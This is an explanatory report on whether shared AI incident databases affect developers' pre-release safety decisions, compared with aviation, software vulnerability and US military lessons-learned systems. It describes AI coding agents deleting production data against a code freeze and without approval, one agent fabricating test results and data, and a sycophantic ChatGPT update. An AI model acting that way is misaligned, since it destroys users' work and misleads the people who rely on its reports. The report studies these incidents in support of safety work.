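# Whether shared AI incident databases influence developers' decisions before release

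## Incident databases, release decisions and what influence means

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Examples include a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian, police arresting the wrong person after a false facial recognition match, and a coding agent deleting a company's data. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Several organisations now publish collections of incidents and near misses. A collection is a shared incident database if organisations other than the one where the incident happened can read it.

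Shared incident databases are meant to let developers look up what went wrong with earlier AI systems before releasing a new model, so that they can avoid repeating it. It is unclear whether developers use them this way, especially at companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time), where there is little direct evidence. Some people expect shared records to do for AI what they did for aviation. Others point to older repositories, such as military ones, that their intended readers mostly did not use, or think that developers learn from their own failures and private contacts instead.

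### The public collections

Each database defines "incident" differently. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) explains that the AI Incident Database includes both alleged harms and near-harms, so a near miss can have its own entry. Aviation, by contrast, separates incidents from accidents. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an "incident" if the crew put it out quickly and an "accident" if it burns them.

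McGregor's paper introduced the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020 as a project of the Partnership on AI, which brings together technology companies and civil society groups. A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs the database. Anyone can submit a link to a published account, usually a news story, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. The database's *About* page lists two incident editors. It credits one, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93.

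The database's contents depend a good deal on what a very small staff has had time to look for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 148 new incident numbers between May and July 2026, which took the series to 1618. Scams and impersonation made up the largest group, with 27; agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse had 11. He warned readers not to treat such clusters as rates of harm. One batch of entries came from Kosovo because he noticed reports of manipulated election media there and worked backwards through the local press.

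The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, listed about 18,935 items in mid-November 2026. Software collects them from news articles, and AI writes the summaries. Each entry has a date, a country, tags for the industry, the people affected and the type of harm, and a paragraph explaining why the event counts as an incident (harm has happened) or a hazard (harm could plausibly follow). "Hazard" is a much looser term than "near miss". For example, the hazards listed over two days in November 2026 included Norway's limits on new data centres and an official's forecast of job losses in Germany. So although the monitor has nearly twelve times as many items as the AI Incident Database has incident numbers, the difference in how many failures a developer could learn from is far smaller.

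The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository grew out of a list kept by Charlie Pownall, who worked in reputation management. It defines an incident as a sudden disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that becomes public. People review its records. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) combined it with the AI Incident Database to study 499 incidents, tagging each with the harm, the people affected and the failure that caused it. They left out the OECD monitor because it gathers items automatically and defines "incident" more broadly.

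The MIT AI Incident Tracker is a layer on top of the first collection, the AI Incident Database, rather than a fourth collection. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes 1,600 incidents, all from that database, which a language model sorts by risk, cause and severity. Each record in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* adds severity scores for ten kinds of harm and a rating of the quality of the underlying information. The scores need some caution because expert reviewers can disagree about severity. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately rated the same ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models did as well or better, a result that reflects the difficulty of rating harm from news stories as much as the models'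 ability.

### One entry

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was trying out an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software with plain-language instructions. The agent wiped a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that this destroyed data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems.

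The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* summarizes the event in three sentences, covering the deletion, the agent's fabrication of test results and data, and the resulting loss of data and trust. The entry also lists the date, the parties alleged to have built and deployed the system, the parties harmed, the editor's name, and links to five press reports. An automated classification puts the event under "lack of capability or robustness" and records that AI caused it unintentionally after deployment. The editors also link to a similar case from the same month, in which Google's Gemini CLI, a coding tool, reportedly deleted a user's files. The automatic suggestions, based on similar wording, are less helpful and include a security robot that ended up in a fountain and a chess channel that YouTube banned by mistake.

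The entry names neither the underlying language model nor the technical cause of the deletion, so a developer who wanted to rebuild the failure as a test would need other sources. The AI-written reasoning in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, which seems to be wrong. According to the AI Incident Database entry, the agent wrongly claimed that the deletion could not be rolled back. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* reports that Replit's chief executive later said the data had been restored.

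### From a list of risks to a system card

Developers assess a frontier model before release by identifying risks, testing for them and reviewing the results. Companies differ in the details, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a model for writing and running code, shows the usual sequence.

Pre-release safety work starts with a list of risks. At OpenAI, part of the list comes from the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Other risks are specific to the product. For example, a coding agent given an innocent request such as "clean the folder" may run a command that erases a user's work. A past incident could influence this step by adding a failure to the list that nobody in the company had thought of.

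Next, staff design and run tests. For cyberattacks, OpenAI used hacking puzzles, a set of real vulnerabilities in web applications, and simulated networks that the model must break into from start to finish. An incident record could supply the scenario for a test, and OpenAI does refer to past events in this part of the card. It had analysed earlier cybersecurity incidents that caused severe harm, found that each had required the same three skills, and matched its three tests to them. But these were cybersecurity incidents in general, and OpenAI names no database as their source. The analysis also did not give rise to all the tests, since the simulated networks date from April 2025, several months before the analysis appeared in a card.

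Developers then add safeguards, which often require more testing. OpenAI runs its coding agents in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) with network access off by default. It also trained the model against a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone, and built a new test to check that the training had worked. The Replit record would be relevant at this stage because it describes a freeze that did not stop an agent that could run commands.

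Senior staff decide whether to release a model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership review the evidence. They had judged earlier models to be below the "High" level in cybersecurity, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed the thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI applied the safeguards for that level because it could not rule out that the model had reached it. Besides approving or rejecting a model, reviewers can delay it, limit who gets it or release it in phases, as OpenAI did with its GPT-5.6 models. A past incident could count in these decisions as evidence of how likely or how bad a failure is.

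Last, the developer publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. By then it is too late for an incident record to change much, but a mention in the card may be the only evidence outsiders see that the developer used the record earlier.

### Five degrees of influence

People who ask whether incident databases "work" can mean at least five things, each of which calls for its own evidence.

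1. *Knowing of a database.* Staff at the developer are aware that it exists. A survey could establish this.
2. *Consulting it.* Someone searches or reads past records while preparing a plan, design or risk assessment. Search logs or citations would show it. Rules that ask developers to look at past incidents, such as the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, bear most directly on this degree.
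3. *Changing an assessment.* The developer lists a risk, runs a test or adds a safeguard that it would otherwise have left out. Drafts from before and after the search would be good evidence.
4. *Changing a release decision.* The developer delays, restricts or withholds a model that it would otherwise have released as planned. Outsiders rarely see the minutes that would settle this.
5. *Preventing harm.* Fewer people suffer the failure, or they suffer less from it. This takes data on how often the failure happens and how much people use the system.

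Data deletion by coding agents shows how easily one degree of influence can be mistaken for another. Incident 1152 is dated 18 July 2025. Exactly four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) introduced the test for destructive actions that the later card also describes. A reader comparing the two documents might conclude that a widely reported incident at another company had changed OpenAI's assessment.

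OpenAI gave a different reason: during training, its staff had observed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered the user's edits. The remedy, a simulated user who makes conflicting edits, fits that observation better than it fits the Replit case, which involved a live database under a freeze. The Replit case may still have contributed, since a system card contains only the reasons a developer chose to publish. But the order of events is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI consulted an incident database, and the stated reason suggests that OpenAI would have built the test anyway.

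A changed assessment also does not guarantee a changed decision or less harm. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of its GPT-5.6 models, on 9 July 2026, two weeks after publishing a system card for it. Сизов (2026) reported in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* that the card warned the model tended to treat actions as allowed unless the user had clearly forbidden them, and could be careless with destructive ones. In simulated use, the model also showed more "severity 3" behaviour, a category that includes deleting data without approval, than its predecessor. Within days of the release, one user had lost nearly all the files on his Mac and another his whole production database. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*, OpenAI said that most cases occurred when users ran the agent with full access and no sandbox, and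 that the model sometimes deleted the user's home directory by mistake while trying to set up a temporary directory.

OpenAI had looked for the failure, found it and described it in print, but users still lost files. The testing may have made the deletions less common than they might otherwise have been, but nobody has published the rate that would show this. OpenAI also held the models back for some weeks, which someone counting changed decisions could mistake for a response to this failure. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* attributes the delay to a request from the US government, which feared misuse of the technology.

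Repeated incidents don't show that the databases have failed, either. Deletions continued after Incident 1152. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) records a case from March 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Code destroyed a website's live systems and backups during a server migration. The AI Incident Database has an entry on an agent that erased a company's database in nine seconds that spring, and another on a production database wiped in August by a command meant for a disposable test copy. But these entries don't include how many people were running such agents, or how often, so the rate of deletions could have fallen even if their number grew.

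A database influences a developer if the developer acts differently than it would have without the database. Suppose, as a best case for influence, that an OpenAI engineer had read Incident 1152 in August 2025 and proposed a test for destructive actions the same day. That would be a documented consultation followed by a changed assessment. If the company's own training runs would have led to the same test by November, the database would have brought the test forward by about three months.

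The comparison is especially hard to make for databases built from news, because developers can read the news too. Every account of the Replit case in the AI Incident Database was already public when an editor added it. Companies also learn from their own mistakes, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and reviewed the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Convincing evidence of influence would probably involve either a record that the developer was unlikely to find elsewhere, such as a failure covered only in a local newspaper, or a list of risks that staff wrote before they searched the database and revised afterwards.

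## The case for shared records: aviation, software security and AI

The argument for shared incident databases is that AI failures repeat and that even well-meaning developers often fail to foresee them. It also holds that a searchable record of past failures would give developers the knowledge they lack, and that they would act on it. McGregor argued along these lines when he introduced the AI Incident Database, using aviation's accident records and the numbered list of known software flaws as models. People in both fields do act on these records, but those who do the work, such as airline mechanics and system administrators, mostly respond to an order or an automatic alert, and seldom to something they looked up themselves.

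### From a past failure to a changed product

AI failures do repeat. In 2025 and 2026, coding agents from Replit, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI deleted users' data. But some failures repeat within a single company's products. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the database has many separate entries for crashes of the same models of car, and that one popular translation system can fail many people in the same way. A company can learn about these failures from its own complaints and logs. A shared record is most useful when a failure at one company is about to happen at another.

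The second step, that developers do not foresee failures, is also easy to believe. In Practical AI's *AI incidents, audits, and the limits of benchmarks* (2026), McGregor described a man who was fined for a traffic offence involving a car that wasn't his. The camera had photographed a pedestrian whose shirt read "Knitter", and a bag strap across the letters made them look like the man's number plate. An engineer is unlikely to have thought of that in advance.

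Before the database existed, a developer looking for past AI incidents had to go through lists of links that individuals kept on Google Docs and GitHub. McGregor wanted a database people could search by topic. He also collected several reports on each incident, partly because journalists use different words for the same event, so having more reports makes a search more likely to find it.

His paper describes how employees might use it. A product manager planning video recommendations for children finds that YouTube Kids once recommended inappropriate videos, and adds requirements for content moderation. An engineer working on a self-driving car reads about a woman in China who was shamed for jaywalking after a camera system mistook her picture on the side of a bus for her, and adds pictures of people to the car's safety tests.

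The third employee is a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. She searches the database for "translate" and gets 40 reports. One describes a user who was arrested because his "good morning" was mistranslated as "attack them". She learns that no technical fix can rule out such mistakes, but that companies can reduce the harm, for instance by labelling the text as a machine translation. The network launches the feature with a label. This would be a consultation followed by a changed assessment, though the release goes ahead as planned.

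This works only if the risk officer knows about the database, searches it before the launch and searches for a word that appears in the reports. It also helps that a label takes almost no effort to add. She would have had a much harder time persuading her colleagues if the only remedy had been to delay the launch by six months.

McGregor considered how the database could persuade people. Every incident has its own link, which an employee can send to a sceptical manager, and he wrote that once harms are on record "it becomes impossible to proceed in ignorance" of them. But a company can know about a harm and proceed anyway. In a 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Sobering Up on AI Progress w/ Dr. Sean McGregor*, he said that companies have strong "immune systems" that protect the profit motive. He advised anyone who wants a company to earn less for the sake of safety to push for it through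 public policy. The fourth step, from knowing to acting, is therefore the weakest part of the argument, at least where acting is expensive.

### Who uses the records

McGregor wrote his three stories before the database opened to the public, so they describe what he hoped people would do. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists system architects, product developers, public relations managers and researchers among its actual users, but gives no numbers. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) writes that the site had over 400,000 active users in 2025 and that central banks, intergovernmental organisations, compliance start-ups, corporations, consultants and teachers rely on it, but he doesn't name any AI laboratory.

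Traffic figures can't show whether anyone searched the database before a release, or what they did after searching. In November 2025, visitors downloaded enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times. McGregor wondered whether some of them were AI agents, and the rest could include engineers from an AI laboratory.

The best-documented interest in the database comes from people who advise or check companies. Before the launch, accounting firms, consultancies, law firms and research institutes had asked to collaborate. McGregor now hopes to fund the database through the governance, risk and compliance industry, whose companies already buy advertisements on Google searches for its name. These readers could influence developers indirectly. For example, a bank's compliance officer might read about an incident and ask the bank's AI supplier how it prevents the same thing. But this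 influence would mostly come after the model's release.

Companies have also contributed less than McGregor hoped. He expected businesses and governments to keep their own incident records and share them, but concedes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) that this "has not materialized in the way we hoped". He blames liability, because a company that writes an honest account of a harm may have to give it to the lawyers of someone suing it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that only 5.8% of new incidents had received an official response since the database began collecting responses. Companies can read the database without adding to it, but they have less reason to read it if nobody adds inside knowledge.

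### Aviation

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates, with help from the manufacturer, the airline and the unions. It then publishes a cause and safety recommendations. The board can't order anyone to follow them, but the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can. If the FAA decides that a type of aircraft has an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or replace something by a deadline. Airlines may not fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. The airline adds the job to its maintenance schedule, and the mechanic may do the work without ever reading the accident report.

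Records of past failures can have no effect if nobody is ordered to act on them, as happened before a UPS cargo plane crashed in Louisville on 4 November 2025. The MD-11's left engine came off during take-off, and 15 people died. Investigators found that a bearing in the engine's mount had cracked all the way round. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes a February 2011 letter from Boeing to MD-11 operators about four earlier failures of what appears to be the same part. All four had started at the same groove. Boeing told operators how to check for the problem and offered a new bearing without the groove, but it didn't forbid the old one, and it judged that a failure would not endanger a flight.

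UPS never required the detailed inspection. According to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026), the company said that it had relied on Boeing's judgement and that Boeing had put the procedure in the maintenance manual but not in the federally approved schedule that would have made it compulsory. After receiving reports of seven flawed bearings, Boeing persuaded the FAA to let airlines inspect less often, every 29,260 flights instead of every 19,900. Boeing and FAA officials later admitted that they had misunderstood the risk.

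This was a far better record than most AI incident databases could offer. It gave the part number and the exact place where the cracks began, and the manufacturer sent it directly to the companies that flew the aircraft. But it lacked a correct assessment of how serious the problem was, and no order came until after the crash. Austrian Wings' *Absturz der MD-11F von UPS* (2026) notes that a worldwide ban on flying the MD-11 and the related DC-10 and MD-10 followed shortly afterwards. The FAA imposed it through emergency airworthiness directives, without waiting for the investigation to finish.

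Recommendations can stall too. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB issued 50 recommendations. According to AVweb's *NTSB*, the board has rated the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 as unacceptable. One of the disputed recommendations would require cockpit equipment that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. In simulations, this equipment could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the impact. A US National Academies review, described in UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026), found that the FAA and the army had not done enough to identify and address recurring collision risks before the accident.

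Accident investigations also leave out most near misses. The Aviation Safety Reporting System helps fill this gap: pilots, flight attendants and mechanics send it confidential accounts of things that went wrong. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) puts the total at over a million reports. The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn those at other airlines.

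NASA runs the US aviation reporting system so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the regulator that could punish them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, argue that this separation matters because people won't volunteer information if they expect a fine. They found that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, since the two goals call for opposite designs. AI incident databases built from news reports partly avoid this problem because they don't need companies' cooperation, but they miss information that only the companies have.

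McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970, and credits it partly to the industry's habit of examining its failures. Better engines, navigation and training would have saved many lives anyway, although accidents also led to the adoption of some technology. After the 1974 crash, for instance, the FAA made airlines install devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, so both the devices and the accident deserve some of the credit. There was never a comparable airline industry without accident records, so nobody can say what share of the fall is due to them. There is much better evidence that particular failures led to particular changes, because each airworthiness directive states the problem that prompted it.

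### Software security

In software, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme assigns a number to each publicly disclosed flaw, so that the person who finds it, the company that repairs it and the customers who use the product know they mean the same one. The list had 141,076 entries when McGregor wrote in 2020. One of the best-known entries since then is CVE-2021-44228, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that thousands of products use to keep logs. An attacker could take over a machine by getting it to log a particular line of text.

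Many organisations didn't know they were running Log4j, because it came inside other products. A scanning program helps by listing the software and versions on an organisation's machines, comparing them with versions with known flaws, and reporting the matches by CVE number. The administrator doesn't need to have heard of the flaw or think of a search term, so the second and third steps of McGregor's argument, imagining the failure and finding the record, happen automatically.

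An administrator may still get thousands of matches and fix only some of them. Since November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has kept a much shorter catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Civilian federal agencies must fix each one by a deadline, usually within a few weeks (two for the Log4j flaw). Other organisations can use the catalogue as a guide, but the deadlines don't bind them.

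Flaws in the catalogue get fixed faster than others. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security by scanning the internet, reported in 2024 that the median time to fix them was about six months, compared with about twenty months for other flaws. Flaws in both groups had CVE numbers, so even publicly recorded flaws could take a very long time to fix. The catalogue can't explain all of the difference, because organisations have good reason to hurry when attackers are already using a flaw. But Bitsight also found that federal agencies were more likely than other organisations to meet the deadlines, as one would expect if the orders had some effect of their own.

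It is unclear what an AI scanner would look for. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) explain in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* that a flaw in code is there even when nobody is using the program. By contrast, a hiring model that reproduces the bias in its training data is working as trained, and does harm only when an employer uses it on applicants. Aviation is closer to software. Turri and Dzombak note that its failures typically come from faulty parts that many aircraft share, whereas AI failures have tended to depend on the particular system and its setting. The UPS bearing had a part number, but there is no such identifier for a behaviour like misleading upset users.

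Attacks on AI systems fit the software model better. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), McGregor describes security as commercially simpler than accidents because companies already work together on it. He would also count misuse as a security incident when a company's hosted model fulfils a request it is supposed to refuse. A laboratory could store such a request and try it on its next model. He now advises governments to collect AI security incidents first and broaden the collection later.

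### Turning AI records into action

Critics of the comparison can therefore accept that shared records helped in aviation and software but still doubt that an AI database will do the same. In those fields, investigators, regulators and scanners connect the record to the person who acts on it, and AI has few equivalents. Richards and colleagues note that AI databases have no investigators. Wei and Heim found that eight of the nine safety-critical US industries they studied had reporting systems besides independent databases. They also doubt that the AI databases have enough support from industry and government to teach developers much. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society.

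One reply is that the intermediaries came later in other fields too, and needed records to work with. A CVE number, like an AI incident record, doesn't fix anything by itself. McGregor deliberately copied that arrangement. The database would provide numbered incidents, and other people would use them to build tools and analyses. This is a fair defence of the database as a foundation, but its influence then depends on whether anyone builds those tools and analyses.

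Some supporters of shared records want the government to build them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an independent agency to investigate the root causes of serious AI incidents, alongside mandatory and voluntary reporting. Investigations can reveal more than news stories do. Richards and colleagues cite a study of the first self-driving car crash to kill a pedestrian. The study drew on official investigations and identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones.

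There is less agreement about how reporting would affect companies. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national database, argues that taking part would protect a company in court by showing that it had acted responsibly. McGregor's worry about lawsuits suggests the opposite. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, thinks sweeping requirements could produce a lot of paperwork and little useful information. He would limit reporting to critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

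McGregor also recommends that companies collect records of their own incidents and use their lawyers as intermediaries, who would translate the incidents into engineering requirements without creating new legal risks. Engineers would then receive requirements much as mechanics receive maintenance tasks. In June 2026, McGregor was still designing such a process, which would mainly use a company's own incidents, not shared ones.

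The closest thing to a scanner so far comes from Trustible, a compliance company that sponsors the AI Incident Database. Kornilova and colleagues explain that searching by product name works badly because a popular model accumulates incidents from many unrelated uses, while the most relevant incident may involve a different model. Trustible compares purposes instead. For each incident, a language model writes the statement of purpose that someone might have written before the system went into use. It also reduces a company's description of its planned system to a statement of purpose. Software then measures how similar the two statements are in meaning. A company planning a coding assistant would see an incident in which someone else's assistant produced unlicensed code, without having to search for it.

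This answers part of the objection, since it removes the need to think of the right search. The paper acknowledges that the summaries can be wrong, and that finding no match doesn't mean there is no risk, because the database mostly contains what journalists and academics noticed. It gives no figures on how often a match led a company to change anything.

The method also suits a company with a specific plan better than it suits a frontier developer. A hospital that wants to summarise patients' notes can state its purpose in a sentence, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to compare, and as the authors note, the intended use may be known only to the user. A frontier developer might do better with tests that are based on past incidents and run automatically on every new model. McGregor describes aviation's use of past crashes as a "regression test", the programmers' term for a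 check that an old fault hasn't come back. Someone would have to write each test and know enough about the original failure to reproduce it.

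## The case that repositories go unread: United States military planners

People who doubt that developers will read AI incident databases can point to the US military. For decades it has kept lessons-learned repositories, which are written records of past experience for later planners to reuse. These have several advantages over databases built from news stories. People who took part in an operation write many of the reports, paid staff collect them, and the intended readers work for the same department. Yet auditors complained in 1979, 1985, 1995 and 2007 that the military made too little use of what it had recorded.

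The auditors worked for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. Their 2007 audit is the most relevant to AI because they asked planners whether they used past lessons while writing plans. The equivalent question for an AI developer's staff is whether they search an incident database before a release.

### What planners told GAO in 2007

GAO's *Military Operations* (2007) concerns plans for stability operations, in which troops keep order, deliver aid and help rebuild a country. Planners had plenty of experience to draw on, because the United States had taken part in such an operation every 18 to 24 months since the end of the Cold War. The auditors visited three combatant commands (Central, European and Pacific), each of which directs US forces in one region. They also spoke to officials at 14 of the commands' subordinate headquarters.

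To find out what planners could have learned, GAO's auditors first looked for lessons themselves. They searched five databases, one from each of the four armed services and one from a joint centre, and added studies from outside the department. From more than 200 reports, they kept 38 that contained original research on recent stability work, mainly in Iraq and Afghanistan. These had over 3,500 lessons and observations. Two analysts separately judged whether each one was relevant, and a third settled disagreements. GAO grouped the 1,074 relevant lessons into 14 themes and used them as a basis for its interviews. Of these lessons, 212 dealt with coordination with organisations outside the department and 55 with language training and interpreters.

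The repositories differed greatly in size. The Center for Army Lessons Learned had 179 staff, sent out teams to interview soldiers, and held about 157,000 documents. Pacific Command's programme had one contractor and about 145 documents.

Two of the three combatant commands told GAO that they didn't routinely use lessons when they developed plans. One subordinate headquarters under Central Command included lessons in its planning, while one under Pacific Command generally did not. Pentagon policy officials said planners were generally aware that they should check for lessons. So most planners seem to have reached the first degree of influence, knowing that the records existed, but many did not reach the second, consulting them.

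### Why they didn't look

GAO gave three reasons. One was the Joint Staff's step-by-step planning manual, which encouraged planners to look at past lessons but didn't require it. The manual also referred them to the Joint Universal Lessons Learned System, which nobody had supported since 1997. That reference was already out of date when the section on lessons was last revised, in July 2000. The error then remained for nearly seven more years, which suggests that few planners had tried to follow the advice.

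Searching was also slow. The auditors had to open each of the five databases, learn how its search worked, repeat the same searches and sort through many kinds of document to find anything relevant. Planners also told them the databases were difficult and time-consuming to use. One official said there was so much information that the hardest part was turning it into usable knowledge. Many planners were also new to the job. At the US Army's headquarters in Europe, only two of the six planners had formal training, and another official estimated that planners needed about a year to become proficient in a post that usually lasted two years.

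Finally, the officers who reviewed plans had no formal way to check whether planners had considered past lessons, so a planner who skipped the search had little reason to fear that a reviewer would send the plan back.

The planners disagreed about whether they needed a rule requiring them to use lessons. One believed his command's ordinary vetting would bring the lessons into a plan anyway. A planner at another command said the arrangements for using lessons were broken because no formal requirement existed. GAO sided with the second planner, but it didn't compare the two commands' plans to see who was right.

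A fourth possible reason, which GAO mentions only briefly, is that some lessons were not worth the search. Policy officials acknowledged doubts about whether the systems held adequate information. One lesson in the databases was that the military should learn what other government agencies could contribute to an operation. A planner at Pacific Command told the auditors that planners had to guess what those agencies could do. Reading the lesson would have confirmed this problem but not helped the planner solve it.

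### The same complaint since 1979

The earlier audits mostly looked at training exercises, which let the military find its mistakes before a war. GAO's *Improving The Effectiveness Of Joint Military Exercises* (1979) reported that the two commands it examined closely had plenty of recorded lessons but had difficulty getting anyone to analyse and apply them. European Command's exercise division had received only the executive summary of the report on a major 1977 exercise, and officials there said they had no real need for full reports except as general information. The 1976, 1977 and 1978 reports on an exercise called CRESTED CAP all described units arriving without all their field gear and crews who hadn't been trained to load their assigned munitions.

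The US Air Force's headquarters in Europe already had a computer system that could search past problems by keyword. GAO's auditors tried it and were convinced that it could help people plan exercises. But the command wasn't making full use of it, and an official called it very obscure compared with other programmes. The system's limited contents make this an imperfect test, but it is early evidence that people may ignore a database even when it is easy to search.

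The Joint Staff agreed in 1979 to build one system for all the commands. According to GAO's *Management Of The Joint Chiefs Of Staff Exercise Program Has Been Strengthened* (1985), a technical review found one of three proposed designs feasible and clearly better than the others, but the Joint Chiefs dropped the project in April 1981 and encouraged each command to develop its own system. These systems couldn't exchange information. The Joint Chiefs' system tracked only problems that needed high-level action, and by July 1983 it had taken in problems from just 13 of about 350 exercises held since 1978.

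Participants in one large exercise, PROUD SABER 83, proposed 567 problems for the Joint Chiefs' system, which accepted 125. One of the 442 left out was the Army's finding that government agencies were making incompatible plans for mobilisation. One agency expected two years to prepare and another only six months. The Joint Chiefs classified this as a "lesson learned", their label for a failure to follow procedures that were already adequate, and took no action. The Army assumed that the Joint Chiefs were dealing with the problem and left it out of its own system, so nobody was responsible for fixing it even though it was on record.

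The department reasonably told GAO that tracking every problem would hide the important ones, and GAO agreed that not everything in a database needed follow-up. But even the reports that described problems in full seem to have had few readers. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the department, found in 1982 that the services didn't take the time to read reports written after exercises, though it called its evidence "fragmentary".

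Of the four audits, GAO's *Military Training* (1995) comes closest to giving usage figures. One Air Force command held more than 4,000 lessons but received only about 30 requests for information in 1993 and about one a week in 1994. Units had to ask for lessons by post, and one unit didn't know that its command had a database. The Marine Corps sent its lessons on CD-ROM to more than 500 organisations, but one unit's representative, who had spent over a year at a headquarters, knew of nobody who had used them.

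Some Navy officers said they didn't need their database because they learned from messages, newsletters and colleagues on other ships. Officials in the other services said that leaders heard about the most serious problems at meetings and conferences. GAO replied that this informal approach hadn't worked, since the same problems kept coming back. An Air Force report on the US operation in Somalia found that almost every problem there was already in the Joint Universal Lessons Learned System. The report stated, "We end up paying again to achieve the same undesirable results." The planning manual still recommended that system in 2007.

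### Reading and fixing

The military sometimes repeated mistakes it already knew about, so a repeated mistake doesn't prove that nobody read about the first one. Several exercises between 1978 and 1983 showed that the military had no adequate plans to protect bridges over important shipping channels. People knew about this, but the government hadn't decided whose job it was to guard the bridges. Joint Staff officials also told GAO that poor training on a system for scheduling sea and air transport had come up in almost every exercise since the early 1980s, so they must have known about the record. In such cases the military failed to act on what it knew, and better search software wouldn't have helped.

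In the audits' best example of a record leading to action, the Army analysed friendly-fire incidents at its main training centre from 1990 to 1993 and drew up a plan to reduce them. Incidents there fell by more than half. The 1995 audit's summary dates the fall from the start of the plan, but a later chapter dates it from 1990, in which case some of the improvement may have come before the plan. The audit also doesn't separate the plan's effect from the effects of other changes at the centre.

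Despite those doubts, this is the strongest evidence in the four audits that a military repository prevented mistakes. Individual units didn't have to search for lessons, because analysts found a pattern across many incidents and the Army acted on it centrally. The other services and the Joint Staff didn't routinely look for trends. The Navy would have had difficulty doing so, because it rejected new lessons that resembled ones already in its database and so lost the evidence that a problem was recurring.

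### The requirement the department declined to write

In 2007 GAO recommended that the department direct planners to include lessons as they developed plans. It also wanted reviewers to verify that planners had considered the lessons and adopted them where appropriate. These changes would have addressed the weak guidance and the lack of a check, two of the three causes GAO had found.

The department "partially" agreed but promised no new steps. It replied that its planning methods already took lessons into account and that doing so was at the heart of all effective planning. GAO answered that its auditors had found only sporadic use and that the manual encouraged planners to review lessons but didn't direct them to. The department was describing how planners were meant to work, and higher-level policy supported its account. GAO itself said the department's new guidance on stability operations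 required considering past lessons. But that general policy hadn't become a step in the manual or an item for reviewers to check.

GAO also suggested that Congress require the department to report on its progress each year, but Congress took no action. GAO eventually closed the recommendation on planners and reviewers as "not implemented". According to GAO, the department's explanation was that "this is already being done".

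The label "implemented" isn't always a reliable guide to what changed, either. GAO lists all its 1995 recommendations as implemented, including one that the Navy, the Air Force and the Joint Staff analyse their lessons for recurring problems. But according to the accompanying notes, the Joint Staff lacked the resources to do this, and the Navy, short of money for analysts, was considering using reservists.

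The department never adopted the 2007 proposal, so the military audits can't show whether a requirement backed by a check would have made planners use the lessons. NASA's experience is closer to a test because the agency did require project managers to consult past lessons.

### After 2007

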